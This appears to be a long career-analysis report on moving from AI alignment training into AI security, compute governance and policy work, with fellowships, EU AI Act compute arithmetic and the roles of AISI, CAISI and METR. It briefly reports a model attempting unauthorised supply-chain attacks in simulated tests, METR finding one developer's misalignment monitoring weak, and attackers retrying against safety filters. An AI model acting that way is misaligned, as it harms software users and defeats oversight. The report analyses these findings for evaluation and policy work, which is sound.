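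Some trainees already work on AI security. MATS lists security, AI control and model internals among the subjects its empirical fellows can study. One mentor's stream, described in MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, includes fixing faulty benchmarks for the security of AI agents. It also covers provable defences, which mathematically guarantee that small enough changes to an input won't change a model's output.

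The field also has unsolved problems that need researchers. The draft SL5 standard would have developers screen all outside data for hostile content, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods don't stop sophisticated attackers. A security engineer can build the isolated system that holds data for inspection, but improving the detector is a machine-learning problem. The draft also treats misaligned models as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to them for later versions. People trained in AI control could help write those measures.

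Trainees may need more practice at assuming an intelligent opponent. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests in a test. That would be an excellent result for many classifiers, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one request through. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can block suspicious accounts, but the filter's average success rate is still a poor guide to how well it would stop someone who learns from each failure.

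### Testing models' cyber abilities

Trainees can help with elicitation and analysis, as in other evaluations, but a security specialist is better at judging whether a task resembles a real break-in and whether a flaw the model reports is genuine. A team needs both sets of skills, though not necessarily in the same person.

For its AI security stream, Anthropic's *Fellows Program* favours experience in finding software flaws and in empirical machine-learning research, but requires neither. Applicants must be fluent in Python and able to work full-time for four months. The projects it highlights include one on how well AI agents find flaws in blockchain contracts and another that built software for testing AI control. An alignment trainee could do the control project with little retraining, but would probably want a security specialist's help with the blockchain project.

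Defensive tests also need both research skill and security experience. In one MATS stream, fellows build benchmarks from a security company's records of real incidents. A trainee can turn these records into a well-designed test, but is less likely to know which details an investigator would find important.

### Whether AI is easier to learn than security

80,000 Hours judges AI easier to learn than security. It reasons that security staff mostly need conceptual knowledge of AI, which they can teach themselves or pick up at work, while security takes long practice. It describes its career profile as based on an in-depth investigation, but the profile doesn't compare people who moved from AI into security with people who moved the other way.

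The entry requirements of training programmes partly support the judgement. *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, a listing for a four-month research programme, requires a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no AI experience. MATS's *Systems Security* asks for "real depth in systems or security work" and lists machine-learning expertise as a bonus.

Course lengths fit the same pattern. 80,000 Hours suggests a week-long bootcamp for security professionals who want to catch up on AI. A course in the other direction, from AI into security, took four weeks in August 2025 and taught only the fundamentals, according to *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*. Neither course claims to produce experts. The people who design these programmes also belong to the same small field as 80,000 Hours, so they may share its assumption without having tested it.

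The judgement is most convincing for securing weights and data centres, where most of the work would be familiar to a security engineer at a bank. It is much less convincing for protecting models from tampering, because inventing a better detector for poisoned data takes more than a conceptual understanding of AI. A security engineer would have to learn to train models and run experiments, which could take as long as it would take a trainee to learn security. In testing cyber abilities, either the trainee or the engineer could become useful sooner, depending on which skills the team already has.

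Even hardware security research doesn't always require hardware experience. One stream in MATS's security track studies what chips reveal about the models running on them. Its fellows must have trained or fine-tuned a small language model and know basic electronics, but they don't need to have worked with hardware.

80,000 Hours advises beginners to join MATS, Astra or SPAR, which looks inconsistent with all this because these programmes mostly teach AI research. Part of the explanation is that its judgement is about who can fill urgent posts now, while its advice is about where people with neither security nor AI research skills should start. It also counts AI control as security, so a beginner who becomes an expert in one control technique at MATS has entered AI security by its definition.

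80,000 Hours' advice works less well for someone who wants to protect model weights. MATS expects applicants to its security track to be fluent already in a field such as cryptography, operating systems or security engineering. It also distinguishes the track from work on jailbreaks and robustness to hostile inputs, the security research an alignment trainee is most likely to have done. Someone who has followed the advice by finishing MATS's empirical track may still not qualify for the security track.

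Learning on the job could also be difficult at a small AI safety organisation. 80,000 Hours warns that security staff there may have no colleagues with security experience and should be comfortable working with little feedback. That may suit someone with ten years in the profession, but a trainee needs experienced colleagues to catch their mistakes. An established security team would be a better place to learn, even if its work had less to do with AI.

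### Courses and fellowships

Two of the available courses are designed for people who know AI better than security. The organisers of the August 2025 bootcamp expected participants to have a good background in deep learning and suggested ARENA's material as preparation, so an ARENA graduate would have been ready for it. Participants studied general security, the security of AI infrastructure and attacks on machine-learning systems, then spent the last week on a project with a mentor. The organisers covered all expenses.

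AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* is a free course of two to six weeks. Most days begin with a past security breach and a protective measure that might have prevented it, and participants then build the measure in a lab. The course also aims to help people assess security proposals and contribute to technical discussions. A trainee could use those skills in an evaluation or policy job without becoming a security engineer.

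ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, has the most open entry rules. Its *About the Fellowship* page sets no formal requirement except a minimum age of 18. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* lists tracks in governance, technical governance and technical safety, so a fellow who wants to study security has to fit the project into one of these. 80,000 Hours suggests ERA as a way to learn about a specific security problem, but in its advice to experienced people.

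| Programme | Length | Security background | AI background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 4 months, 8–30 hours a week | Essential | Not needed |
| MATS systems security | 10 weeks | Depth in security or systems | Preferred |
| Anthropic security fellows | 4 months, full-time | An advantage | An advantage |
| AI Security Bootcamp, 2025 | 4 weeks | Beginners welcome | Good background in deep learning |
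| AI Security Forum bootcamp | 2–6 weeks | Not needed | No formal requirement |
| ERA | 10 weeks | No formal requirement | No formal requirement |

Trainees with a background in mathematics can also work in formal methods, which use proofs to check that software meets its specification. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* describes part-time projects that apply formal methods to AI and security. It argues that as AI makes code easy to write, the difficult part becomes specifying what the code should do and checking that it does it. The University of Warwick in Britain also runs an eight-week course, *AI Security Safety Bootcamp 2026*, which accepts people from academia, industry and government and costs £3,000 plus accommodation.

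Few of these programmes publish results that would help a trainee choose. Anthropic reports that 25–50% of fellows in previous rounds received a full-time offer. It also reports on its Alignment Science Blog that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. These results are good, but they cover the whole programme, including people who studied alignment. Anthropic can't sponsor visas for fellows, which rules out many applicants from outside the US, Britain and Canada.

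MATS's figure of 75% combines AI safety and security, so it doesn't show the share for security alone. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* includes testimonials from twelve fellows, who describe benefits such as faster professional development. No published evidence shows whether participants in the two bootcamps later got security jobs.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviewed the field in spring 2026 and found very few programmes that train people for AI security. Most of those described here either are aimed at people who already know security or last only a few weeks. None offers the year or two of supervised practice that a trainee would probably need before protecting a frontier developer's model weights. People elsewhere in the security profession have usually got that practice in a junior job.

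### Junior and senior jobs as AI finds more flaws

Junior security jobs may be getting harder to find just as trainees need them. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company held back in April 2026, had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Finding flaws faster creates more work for the people who confirm, prioritize and repair them, but AI can also do part of that work.

GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* reports that AI helped software maintainers investigate and respond to problems faster, while the maintainers still supplied the context and judgement and took responsibility for what they released. One project, OpenClaw, used the programme to write an incident response plan and audit its automated workflows. GitHub sells AI tools, so it has an interest in this account. If the account is right, experience becomes more valuable as AI takes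 over routine investigation.

Job adverts show a similar shift towards senior staff. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports figures from the AI Workforce Consortium for the G7 countries. Over a year, adverts with senior titles grew by 65% and those with junior titles by 5.9%, so the ratio of junior to senior adverts fell by about 36%. The share of security adverts asking for AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5%.

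Kervin (2026), in *More cyber jobs, fewer ways in for new talent*, attributes beginners' difficulty entering the field to AI tools, small teams and broader job descriptions. Technical security jobs are also becoming more strategic, according to the consortium's analysis reported in Coker's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (2026). However, the number of junior adverts still rose slightly, so the figures show that beginners are falling behind, not that junior jobs are disappearing.

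When Cisco asked employers which skills they struggle to find in junior candidates, 49% named hands-on experience with AI agents and 48% named technical depth in security. Many alignment trainees already have the first, having spent months working with agents. That experience won't make up for a lack of security knowledge, but trainees who acquire some could have an advantage over other beginners.

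None of these figures isolates the effect of AI finding software flaws. The consortium's results appeared in August, four months after the Mythos announcement, so much of the hiring they describe probably came before it. Cisco, which leads the research according to Markovic's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026), also sells security products. The adverts cover the whole security industry, where conditions may differ from those at frontier developers, which ask for security skills in nearly half of the posts on 80,000 Hours' job board.

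Nobody yet knows whether AI will create more junior security work than it removes. A large backlog of flaws could keep beginners busy checking reports and testing repairs, or AI agents could do that work too, leaving a few senior people to approve the results. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists this as a major uncertainty for anyone planning new security courses and calls for a good forecast. The uncertainty also makes it risky for a trainee to spend two years preparing for a particular security job. Trainees who can already work on protecting models from misuse face less risk, because they can start with the skills they have and learn more security on the job.

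## How far research training prepares people for compute governance and policy posts

Someone who has trained a language model can learn the basic arithmetic of compute governance in an afternoon. Working out what the results mean for a regulation, a chip shipment or an inspection takes longer, because it requires knowledge of hardware, law and trade. General policy posts involve less arithmetic but require knowing how a government works, which few research projects teach.

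### What compute governance staff do

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* explains that governments might find these chips easier to regulate than other inputs to AI because developers need them, officials can count them, and their supply chain is concentrated.

Compute governance staff estimate how much compute a training run takes and draft rules for runs above a set threshold. They also study export controls and chip smuggling, and design ways to verify how chips are used.

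IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance* says that Erich Grunewald wrote the 80,000 Hours profile as a contractor, drawing on his work in a compute governance team. In mid-2023 he estimated that the equivalent of only 13 to 32 full-time workers were doing this work with existential risk as their main concern. That estimate is too old to guide a job search, but it shows how new the field is.

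### Estimating a training run

Suppose a developer plans to train a language model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The total is:

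6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Commission (2025) accepts this formula for some large language models in its guidelines on the AI Act. Under the Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, developers should make the estimate before the main training run starts.

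A rough estimate is good enough for the planned model because its estimated compute is 3.6 times the threshold. The Commission allows an error of 30%, and even 30% less would be 2.5 × 10²⁵. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same data would be harder to judge, because its estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ is just under the threshold and the true figure could be 30% higher, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

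The next step is to work out how many chips the run needs. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes 9 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the developer needs about 10,400 chips to finish in that time.

The number of Nvidia H100 chips needed depends heavily on their assumed speed, which here is about 40% of the theoretical peak. The Commission's own examples assume 50%, at which about 8,400 H100s would be enough. At 30%, the developer would need about 14,000.

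Officials can also estimate training compute from hardware use. They multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, training a small model took 370,000 hours of H100 time, or about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. An official could use this method to check a developer's estimate based on parameters and tokens.

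### Where a trainee would need help

A trainee who has trained models could do the first calculation at once, and would probably notice when the formula doesn't apply. The formula holds only if the model uses all its parameters on every token, and mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of them. If the 400-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. *Training compute thresholds*, a report on the AI Act, lists complex architectures among the difficulties of measuring compute and discusses the need for standard methods.

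Converting a number of operations into a number of chips requires some knowledge of hardware. Few trainees have run thousands of chips at once, so they may not know what share of peak speed is realistic. They could also misread a discrepancy between an estimate from the formula and one from chip activity. Developers often save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. The Commission lets them leave this recomputation out of the total, but the chips still perform it, so the estimate from chip activity may be higher. A specialist would be better at telling whether such a gap has an innocent explanation.

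Deciding which compute to count is partly a legal question. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all of them counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments doesn't. Developers can leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model whose abilities they pass on to another model, a technique called distillation.

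A trainee who has distilled a model might see that this exemption could keep a small but capable model under the threshold. But to propose a good fix, the trainee would need to know whether the exemption was deliberate and whether the Act already covers such models in another way. For example, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk.

These details have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can evaluate models, require a developer to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

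### Setting the threshold

Compute governance staff also advise on where to set thresholds. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold, which dates from 2023. Tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and the Commission had not committed to a change.

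A trainee could quickly work out what a new threshold would cover. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations would remove the presumption of systemic risk from the 400-billion-parameter model. A run of that size would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days at the speed assumed above, so the rule would apply only to developers with access to very large clusters or those willing to train for much longer on smaller clusters.

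Trainees would be less familiar with the politics. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure by itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An adviser who didn't know that might spend months trying to persuade the wrong people.

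### Smuggling and verification

The same arithmetic helps in assessing export controls. The run in the example takes 10,400 chips for 100 days or 2,600 chips for 400 days, so a ban that let a quarter of the chips through might delay the run by ten months without preventing it. A limit that halved each chip's speed would double the number needed, to about 20,800. Whether that many slower chips could work together efficiently depends on how fast they exchange data, and a hardware specialist would have to answer that.

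An IAPS report on chip smuggling into China covers possible routes, quantities and countermeasures. An alignment trainee could calculate what a given number of chips could train, but finding out how many chips smugglers move, and by which routes, requires knowledge of resellers, customs records and export licences.

Verification has a similar division of labour. An inspector who knows only that a data centre ran 10,400 H100s for 100 days can calculate from the chips' peak speed that they performed at most 8.9 × 10²⁵ operations, about two and a half times the figure in the example. But the inspector can't tell whether the operator used the chips to train one large model, train several small ones or answer customers' questions.

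A trainee could help specify what evidence would distinguish these uses. Producing that evidence takes engineering, and 80,000 Hours warns that the system must withstand national governments' attempts to evade inspection. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* advertises this sort of work at Lucid Computing, a company that wants to make AI computing independently verifiable. The work involves building systems in areas such as cryptography, hardware security and networking.

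80,000 Hours thinks the scarcest expertise takes some years of studying or working with hardware. It suggests that people with a relevant degree but no experience first consider a job at a chip company, though it warns that such work could speed up AI progress. It is unsure whether people with no hardware background should choose this path. This advice is about becoming a hardware expert, but a trainee could estimate training runs and look for technical flaws in draft rules without becoming one, especially in a team that already has a hardware specialist and a lawyer.

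### What research training leaves out about government

The managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, what regulatory mechanisms are available or how policy gets made. For example, a trainee who wanted to change a chip export rule might spend months briefing a Senate office without realising that Commerce Department officials could change the details themselves.

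The managers thought much of the important knowledge was tacit, including when to raise an issue, how to build relationships across party lines and how to get a proposal through a bureaucracy. Candidates can look up which agency does what, but the managers believed they had to learn the tacit knowledge through mentorships and internships in government.

They also thought that, among equally analytical candidates, social skills separated those who succeeded in policy from those who struggled. Successful candidates can work with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins and put up with frustrating processes. Research may be poor preparation for this because researchers can hold out for the right answer. An adviser may have to support a threshold that seems badly chosen because it is the only one that will pass.

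These findings come from the smaller governance part of the interviews and are somewhat awkward for MATS, which has its own policy track. The managers considered placements in real policy processes far more valuable than policy projects a fellow completes in isolation.

A separate survey suggests that trainees can close the gap fairly quickly. In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations about their hiring needs. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that general policy experience is important for AI policy jobs, but that one to three years is "plenty". Trainees who want to protect model weights from a hostile state face a much larger barrier.

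The survey and the interviews agree that technical ability isn't enough, that relationships matter, and that people with policy experience are hard to find. Both also imply that a capable newcomer can learn the work without spending a decade in government. They differ over what counts as experience. Barnes includes legal work and building relationships, but also reading widely and contributing to public consultations, which a trainee could do in the evenings. The managers MATS interviewed would probably give the reading much less weight.

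Barnes published the results in a short newsletter and did not say how many of the 38 respondents held each view. They lead AI safety organisations, so their estimate of one to three years is better evidence about think tanks and nonprofits than about a government department with its own hiring rules. Some may also have been among the people MATS interviewed.

Several survey respondents said that, for jobs outside technical AI research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach people enough about AI to be hired if they were talented or had one to three years of experience in a relevant skill. A policy professional could therefore catch up on AI in a few months, perhaps faster than a trainee could learn how a legislature works.

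A trainee's advantage should be greatest in posts where the policy depends on technical details, as it does with compute thresholds. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions unpublished data showing a high need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. A trainee could acquire that combined knowledge within a few years, but becoming an experienced political operator takes much longer.

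### Fellowships and their rules

Several American fellowships give technical people policy experience on the job. Horizon, a nonprofit that places experts in public service, has two programmes for different levels of experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms of the main one. The newer AI Rapid Response Fellowship places people in the executive branch as quickly as possible to work on AI security, according to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026). TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* gives the rules for fellowships in Congress.

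| Programme | Workplace | Usual experience | Citizenship | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow, 2027 | Think tanks | Under 3 years, no PhD | Not specified in the call | Not specified in the call |
| Horizon fellow, 2027 | Agencies, Congress or think tanks | 3 or more years, or a PhD | Not specified in the call | Not specified in the call |
| AI Rapid Response fellow, 2026 | Executive branch | 2–6 or more relevant years | US | Preferred; some offices require it |
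| TechCongress early-career fellow, 2027 | Congress | 2–6 years, including graduate study | US, or eligible for DACA | Not required |

DACA is a US programme for immigrants who arrived as children. Horizon and TechCongress also have senior tracks, which start at about 12 years of experience for Horizon and about eight for TechCongress.

The main Horizon fellowship doesn't require policy experience. From January to March, fellows take a part-time remote course on how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyse policy. They then spend two months finding a host organisation, with help from Horizon. Compared with a research project, this more directly addresses the gap that MATS's interviewees described.

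A trainee who went straight from a bachelor's degree to MATS could only be a junior fellow, spending six months at a think tank. That is well short of the one to three years in Barnes's survey. A trainee with a PhD could spend a year, and possibly a second, in an agency or a congressional office.

TechCongress excludes people who have only a bachelor's degree and no full-time work experience, and internships don't count as full-time work. Its early-career fellowship lasts 11 months. The first three weeks cover subjects such as legislative procedure, committee jurisdictions and oversight letters, and fellows spend the next three finding an office to join. Applicants must write a technology policy memo, so a trainee who has written only research papers would benefit from practising.

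The Rapid Response Fellowship suits trainees with a few years of work experience, because it is meant for people who can contribute from the first day. Its listed areas of expertise include AI evaluations and building machine-learning systems. Fellows' pay starts at $170,000, compared with $130,000 in the main Horizon programme.

A trainee from abroad can't join the Rapid Response Fellowship, and can join TechCongress only if eligible for DACA. An American without a security clearance can apply to both, but will have fewer offices to choose from. TechCongress warns that committees whose work requires clearances may be reluctant to take fellows, and Horizon says a previous clearance greatly speeds up the start of a placement.

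Timing could be another obstacle, because Horizon's two programmes and TechCongress have closed applications for these rounds. TechCongress will next accept applications in summer 2027, for fellows who start in January 2028. A trainee rejected by every alignment team this winter would therefore need something else to do for about a year.

Horizon's Career Accelerator is one option for that period. It runs part-time and online from September to May and offers job-search support to final-year students and financial support to professionals who need three to 12 months to change career, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

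GovAI and IAPS run fellowships that are closer to a research programme. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers workshops, seminars, work-in-progress meetings and sessions with policy experts. According to Opportunities for Youth (2026), IAPS fellows have written policy memos, briefed senior officials and contributed to major reports, and can work on policy in places such as the US, Britain or the EU. This may help them build a record of public work, which Barnes's respondents strongly recommended. 80,000 Hours also points people with hardware expertise to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellows programme.

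Trainees from the EU may have an advantage over Americans, because Barnes's respondents found it hard to hire European citizens who knew about AI, and the AI Office now has rules to enforce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* predicts that people who work on EU governance will probably have to live in Brussels, just as those in US policy need to spend much of their time in Washington.

### What happens to fellows afterwards

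Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles after the fellowship. TechCongress, which has had 95 fellows, reports that about a third stay in government, a third join think tanks or other civil society organisations, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy.

Horizon combines policy and government jobs in one category, so these figures don't show that it is better than TechCongress at keeping people in public service. TechCongress's share might be just as high if it did the same and included policy jobs in industry. Both programmes also choose people who want a policy career, and their fellows include lawyers and experienced professionals, so an alignment trainee's chances could be quite different.

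Every TechCongress fellow so far has found an office, and Horizon matches nearly all its fellows with a host, so the hard part for a trainee is likely to be getting selected. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI governance, at least a few of which had left places unfilled. Some may have struggled to find applicants who met their basic requirements, so a trainee with no policy experience would not necessarily get one of those places.

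Naci Cankaya and Anna Nickelson took different routes from technical work into compute governance and policy. Cankaya studied AI hardware during the training programmes, and current trainees could do the same by choosing a compute governance project before they apply for jobs. Nickelson, a roboticist, learned about policy in a Senate office. More people can take that route, but AI may be only part of the job.

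## What government institutes and outside evaluators can change

Even excellent work by an evaluator or adviser may change nothing if the results never reach someone who can act on them. What someone can achieve in a post therefore depends partly on which models the employer's staff can examine, whether they can publish their findings, and whether anyone can make a developer respond. New recruits have little say over these conditions, some of which changed abruptly in the US during 2026.

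### What three public bodies can do

AISI receives £66 million a year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its US counterpart receives $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That budget would pay 35 people at the $286,000 salary METR has offered for evaluation work, with nothing left for computing. Federal salaries are usually lower, but the US centre would still struggle to test models on AISI's scale.

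Most offers at AISI fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to *Expression of Interest*. A trainee with little work experience would probably start in the lowest band, £65,000 to £75,000. About 40% to 50% of the pay is a technical allowance. AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the rest, so the lowest offer comes with about £11,500 a year towards a pension. Even the top offer is well below what METR pays people to run evaluations.

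AISI makes up for some of this by letting its staff study several developers' models before release, giving them plenty of computing power and allowing them to publish their work. Staff also have a direct route to the prime minister's office, because AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. Recruits must pass a basic security check, and AISI prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, but it may hire people of any nationality. A trainee whose citizenship rules out an American fellowship might still be able to work there.

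AISI's access to models depends on developers' cooperation. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. A company that disliked AISI's findings could stop cooperating, though it would have to explain why to a government it deals with on many other matters.

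The EU AI Office has a much stronger legal position than AISI because it has been able to enforce the AI Act since August 2026. A technical specialist there could produce evidence that leads to a binding decision, whereas an AISI researcher has to persuade someone else to act. METR gives the office technical assistance, so some outside evaluators may also contribute to enforcement. The office has had these powers for only four months, and it isn't yet clear how readily it will use them.

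| Body | Access to models | Power over developers | Use of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Persuasion and publicity | Publishes many of them and briefs ministers |
| US centre | Voluntary agreements | Persuasion | Stopped publishing in 2026; informs officials |
| EU AI Office | Can evaluate models under the AI Act | Fines and orders to withdraw a model | Can use them as evidence for enforcement |

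A trainee could have more influence at AISI than at a regulator, even though the regulator has legal power. A regulator needs evidence that will survive a challenge from a company's lawyers, and a junior specialist may spend months on one case. AISI can publish a result as soon as it is confident in it, and developers, journalists and other governments can then respond.

UK AISI has published some findings that developers would probably have preferred not to see. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI also published an account of its own testing failure in July. A government body that publishes its own mistakes probably isn't suppressing every awkward result, although outsiders can't know what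 it has left out.

### The US centre in 2026

The Commerce Department created the US centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In April 2026 it chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Donald Trump's first term.

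Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department was still onboarding him when it selected Fall. The department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the department hired the director and then fired him.

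Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. If the *Post*'s account is right, having worked at Anthropic was enough for Burns to lose the director's job. A junior evaluator might not face the same treatment, since the choice of a director is much more political. But many trainees have had mentors or fellowships at Anthropic, and they have some reason to ask how a federal employer would view that.

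The centre then lost much of its public role. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre.

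Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the centre had received orders to stop publishing its test results. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was valuable but asked the administration to let the centre continue its work and, where possible, publish it. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and said the centre had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

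Fall resigned three months after his appointment. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't done so by early November.

Some of the centre's work did reach the public that summer through a foreign institute. In July, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Such partnerships may therefore give American evaluators a way to publish some results, although the White House had little reason to hide this one.

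By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement.

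### Whether closeness to the White House helps

According to the Associated Press, critics of the new arrangement worry that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry, and that politics could affect decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Others argue that a small, little-known centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

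The second argument is somewhat persuasive. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), so the White House has a group that might want technical advice. An evaluator who can explain a dangerous result to the right adviser may achieve more than a published report does, and much sooner. The administration ordered Anthropic to disable a public version of Mythos, which shows that it will act against a developer when it believes national security is at stake.

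AISI shows that an institute can be close to political leaders and still publish. It sits inside a government department, and one of its senior staff advises the prime minister, yet it publishes criticism of named models. In the US, closeness may be a smaller problem than the informal reporting line and the fact that the centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders can't tell which findings reached the White House, whether anyone changed them, or what officials decided.

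A formal mandate would make the centre less dependent on whoever holds office. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law making it a permanent unit of its parent institute. A larger budget would also support the optimistic view, but the centre still has $10 million.

The halt to publication also hurts trainees, because someone who spends two years on results nobody outside government can read will find it harder to show a later employer what they did. They may still gain contacts and an understanding of government that a research post wouldn't provide. But they would rely heavily on colleagues' references, and several people have left the centre.

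### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has no legal authority over developers. It can examine what they agree to show it and publish its opinion, so the terms of each review largely determine what METR can achieve. Its work with Anthropic during 2026 shows how much those terms can vary.

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. METR reviewed one on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, first in a version dated 11 February and then in a revision it received on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision in substance.

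In May, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems that speed up AI research. METR (2026) found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

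#### The October review

On 20 October METR published its review of another section of Anthropic's August risk report, on the risk of a misaligned model causing catastrophic harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After feedback, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all its conclusions.

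METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

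The result is more useful than a verdict of safe or unsafe. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that reason will stop applying as models improve. Someone who read only the public report could have missed that, because some of the evidence about monitoring was only in the private version.

#### The November assessment

METR had much better access for its next assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff had company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that under the new terms they could publish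 without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic could still require some redactions.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or a little over six months of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

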